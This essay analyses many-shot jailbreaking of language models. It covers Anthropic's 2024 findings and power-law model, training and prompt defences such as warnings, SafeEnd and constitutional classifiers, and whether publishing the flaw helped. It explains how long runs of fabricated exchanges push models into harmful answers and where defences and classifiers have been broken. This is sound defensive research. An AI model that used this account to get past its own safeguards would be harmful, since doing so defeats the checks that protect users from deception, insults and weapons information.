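The draft was written for cyberattacks on much stronger models, but it is also useful for assessing many-shot jailbreaking as it stood in April 2024. The technique would have scored high on breadth, because it worked in all four categories Anthropic tested, and fairly high on ease, because Anthropic called it very simple. It would have scored low on capability gain, because Claude 2.0 could provide little that a determined person could not find elsewhere. Publication changed only its discoverability, which was already rising as context windows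 grew and other researchers tried longer prompts. Capability gain is the score that has risen since, and it would have risen without publication too, as long as the attack kept working on newer models.

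## Whether the flaw could be fixed, and whether publishing helped

Anthropic's researchers had reason to expect that many-shot jailbreaking would keep working on stronger models, where it would be more dangerous, because the safety training they tried in 2024 delayed the attack without stopping it. Later defences have done much better, though mostly on small models or for a narrow range of subjects.

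### Why more training only delays the attack

The reason lies in Anthropic's power law for the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer:

C × n^(−α) + K

C is the model's initial resistance, α is how fast added shots (*n*) reduce it, and K is the floor. The researchers calculated the probability of specific harmful answers written in advance. Any exact wording is very unlikely, so the trend is more informative than the absolute values.

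Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack starts to work when the value falls to 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. If K is zero, the attacker needs (C ÷ 2)^(1/α) shots.

| C | α | K | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3 | No number is enough |

With α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of shots an attack needs. The researchers acknowledged that this may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But the longest windows had grown about 250-fold in little more than a year, so the protection may not last. Halving α helps far more, and raising K above the threshold stops the attack.

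However, lowering α could also weaken ordinary in-context learning if the attack shares a mechanism with it, as the researchers suspected from the similar curves on harmless tasks. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family often had a higher α, which means the models learned faster from the shots. Anthropic called this particularly concerning, since larger models are potentially the most harmful.

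The researchers also analysed a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Two different mechanisms produced similar power laws, but the team did not establish whether real models use either. Some later research has questioned how much the content of the shots matters, so this explanation may be incomplete.

### What Anthropic tried in 2024

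The researchers tracked how the curve changed during ordinary safety training. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers both raised the intercept, but neither lowered the exponent.

The researchers then trained models on the attack. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten shots, and tested it on attacks of up to 30. In another, they added attacks of up to ten shots to the reinforcement learning of a smaller Claude 2.0 model, so that the scoring system would penalise harmful answers. In both, the intercept rose again, the exponent hardly changed, and K did not shift significantly. The training attacks were short, since many-shot attacks can use hundreds of shots, and the researchers acknowledged that qualitatively different training might work better.

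Changing the prompt worked better. In a test with 205 shots and questions about deception, the undefended model gave a harmful answer 61% of the time. (The main experiment gave 73% for the same category and length, so the set-ups presumably differed.) Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this only to 54%. Putting written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, but how much this reduces the model's usefulness has not yet been measured.

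Anthropic described this result differently in its blog post, crediting a fall from 61% to 2% to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". The matching figures almost certainly come from the same experiment, but the main text of the paper mentions only the warnings, not a step that first checks whether a prompt looks suspicious. Adding warnings to every prompt may make a model overcautious with everybody. Adding them only to suspicious prompts would affect fewer users, but it depends on a classifier that attackers will try to fool. Anthropic may have been describing the kind of system it was deploying and illustrating it with a number from the research. It did not specify which mitigations it already had in place.

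### Whether a complete fix is possible

The theoretical result that Millière cited suggests that no amount of safety training may be enough. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Safety training makes the weight of the ill-behaved part very small, but each sentence of a prompt then shifts weight toward whichever part was more likely to produce it.

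Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt is twice as likely to come from it as from the other part. After 20 sentences the two parts have about equal weight, because 2^20 is roughly a million. If training reduced the starting weight to one in a billion, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. A long enough prompt can overcome any starting weight above zero. Under a further assumption, Wolf and colleagues also proved that protective text at the start of the prompt is only of limited help.

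The proof depends on a real model behaving like such a mixture, with two parts that remain distinguishable as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues found some support for this in Meta's LLaMA models, but the mixture is still a simplification. The result would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, although nobody knows how to confirm this. The proof also covers only what a model writes, so it doesn't rule out a separate system that stops the answer from reaching the user.

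### Training that flattened the curve

Meta reported success with training months after Anthropic's disclosure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes fine-tuning the models on examples in which safe behaviour followed demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. It reports that this effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

This claim is stronger than Anthropic's experiments would suggest. Meta did not report an exponent, so its mitigation may only have raised the intercept a long way. Independent tests of Llama 3.1 8B give more reason for doubt. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that with 48 shots the model gave inappropriate answers to nearly half of one set of harmful questions, and almost always insulted users when the examples did. The mitigation may have worked better on the much larger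 405-billion-parameter model in the same family, which Meta featured in its comparisons with competitors.

Ackerman and Panickssery then tried to repair the 8B model by combining fine-tuning with input sanitisation, which strips a user's text of the markers that show a model who is speaking. Their roughly 4,000 training examples included attacks of 8 to 65 shots that ended in an appropriate reply, as well as ordinary conversations and number puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

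On three of four test sets, the curve flattened or rose slightly, so adding shots no longer helped the attacker. At the longest lengths tested, two AI judges rated 96% to 100% of the repaired model's answers appropriate. The researchers thought they had succeeded where Anthropic had not because their training data included sanitised attacks. Their training attacks were also much longer than Anthropic's, which may have helped.

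The curve still sloped downwards on the fourth set. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would begin to work there at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the 8,192-token window of the model they used, but a small part of a million-token window. They had not solved this for long-context models, though they suspected that training on longer attacks would help if the problem persisted.

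The side effects were small. The repaired model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples just as well. But in long, harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies more often, by 53% to about 20% on one set, apparently because the training had changed the model's style.

### One refusal in the right place

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. As the shots increased, the activations moved steadily away from those typical of harmful requests and towards those typical of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues argued that each shot works like a small step of fine-tuning on harmful data, much as Millière had suggested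 in 2023. Their mathematical argument is an approximation that holds for small changes, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

If harmful examples act like harmful training, a good example might act like a correction. The SafeEnd defence adds one fixed example after the user's prompt, containing a harmful request and a clear refusal. The table compares attack success rates on HarmBench for SafeEnd and an older defence that inserts ten examples of refusals.

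| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues labelled these as results for 32 shots, but elsewhere they gave 63.5% as Llama's rate at 64 shots and 39.5% as the top of Qwen's range. The undefended figures may therefore come from longer attacks, though this makes little difference to the comparison. In a separate test on four models, SafeEnd kept the success rate at about 4% or lower up to 256 shots.

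The position of the example mattered. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58% of the time when the refusal came at the start and 42.5% when the same refusal came in the middle. This probably explains why Anthropic's refusals, which came before the attack, had little effect in 2024, while its warnings, which came before and after it, had a large one.

SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot request and reduced Llama's average score on seven tests of usefulness from 33.9 to 33.6. It barely changed how often Llama refused harmless requests. However, none of the four attacks in the study was designed to defeat SafeEnd, and a company relying on one fixed example would have to assume that attackers would try to get around it.

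Protective text can also lose its effect as a prompt grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a protective system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) worked well in short contexts but did worse than no protective prompt in long ones. Small adjustments to the model's activations at every token kept working. Ackerman and Panickssery had also tried adjusting activations but could not reliably improve on fine-tuning alone, so the details of the method evidently matter.

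### Checking the answer

Anthropic later built separate systems to catch harmful answers even when an attack succeeds against the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of rules, called a "constitution", that describes permitted and prohibited content. They used a language model to generate training examples from these rules, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

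Sharma and colleagues listed many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates, but they did not give a separate success rate for it. There is still good reason to believe them, because the classifier checks only the model's answer. Hundreds of invented exchanges may get the model to comply, but they don't make its answer look less harmful.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, with prizes of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests for general use. A later one blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on real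 traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing with 695,000 queries had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the earlier design. They replaced it with a classifier that evaluates each answer together with the prompt, which about halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but used 50% more compute. To reduce compute use, they added a simple detector that uses the model's activations to flag suspicious exchanges and passes only those to a more compute-intensive check.

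The final system used less than a fortieth of the computing power of that single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

These are the most thoroughly tested defences of the group, but Cunningham and colleagues tested them only on questions about mass-casualty weapons. The 2024 experiments also produced deception, discrimination and insults, and classifiers trained to recognise weapons information would let most of that through.

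### What publication contributed

Publication gave other developers a common test. Meta followed the 2024 paper's method to build the many-shot benchmark described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used the attack to test whether models resist better when they reason longer before answering. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had not trained to resist the attack.

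On arithmetic problems, where the attacker's examples all gave wrong answers, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. For harmful requests, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the standard set and up to 25% on another, and longer reasoning did not obviously help with either. Zaremba and colleagues thought this was partly because people could disagree about which answers broke the rules. Their study is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers found Anthropic's paper useful for testing, but they were studying a general property of reasoning models, not trying to fix this flaw.

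It is harder to tell whether publication led to Meta's mitigation, because its engineers may have heard of the attack beforehand. They would have needed only the method, and perhaps Anthropic's results on defences, to build the mitigation, and a briefing could have given them both.

Some newer models also seem to resist the attack better without an added defence. Chen and colleagues found that at 256 shots the attack worked 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, whereas Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 39% to 73% of the time at 205 shots. The questions and grading differed, so the comparison is rough. The improvement could come from the briefing, the paper or general progress in safety training. It is unclear whether companies still test for many-shot jailbreaking before releasing a model, although academics were still using it as a test in 2026.

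SafeEnd offers the clearest case for publication. Chen and colleagues, who worked at universities in China, Singapore and the United States, built directly on the 2024 paper. They based a defence on a theory of the attack, which is roughly what Anthropic's researchers had hoped outsiders would do. A briefing for AI companies would probably not have reached Chen's group. But the defence took two years to arrive, and the group did not report that any developer had adopted it.

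Ackerman and Panickssery's work is weaker evidence that publishing helped, because Nina Panickssery co-authored the 2024 paper and already knew about the attack. Anthropic's classifiers are almost no evidence, because the company knew about the flaw before publishing it, and nine of the 2024 paper's authors also worked on the first version of the classifiers. Publication also helped people other than defenders, since other researchers published stronger attacks based on the same idea.

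Publication seems to have helped research more than products. It led to at least one promising defence that a private briefing would probably not have produced, and it gave people a standard way to test others. The defences that companies are known to have built could plausibly have come from the briefing or from Anthropic's own work, and there is no public evidence that the paper sped them up.
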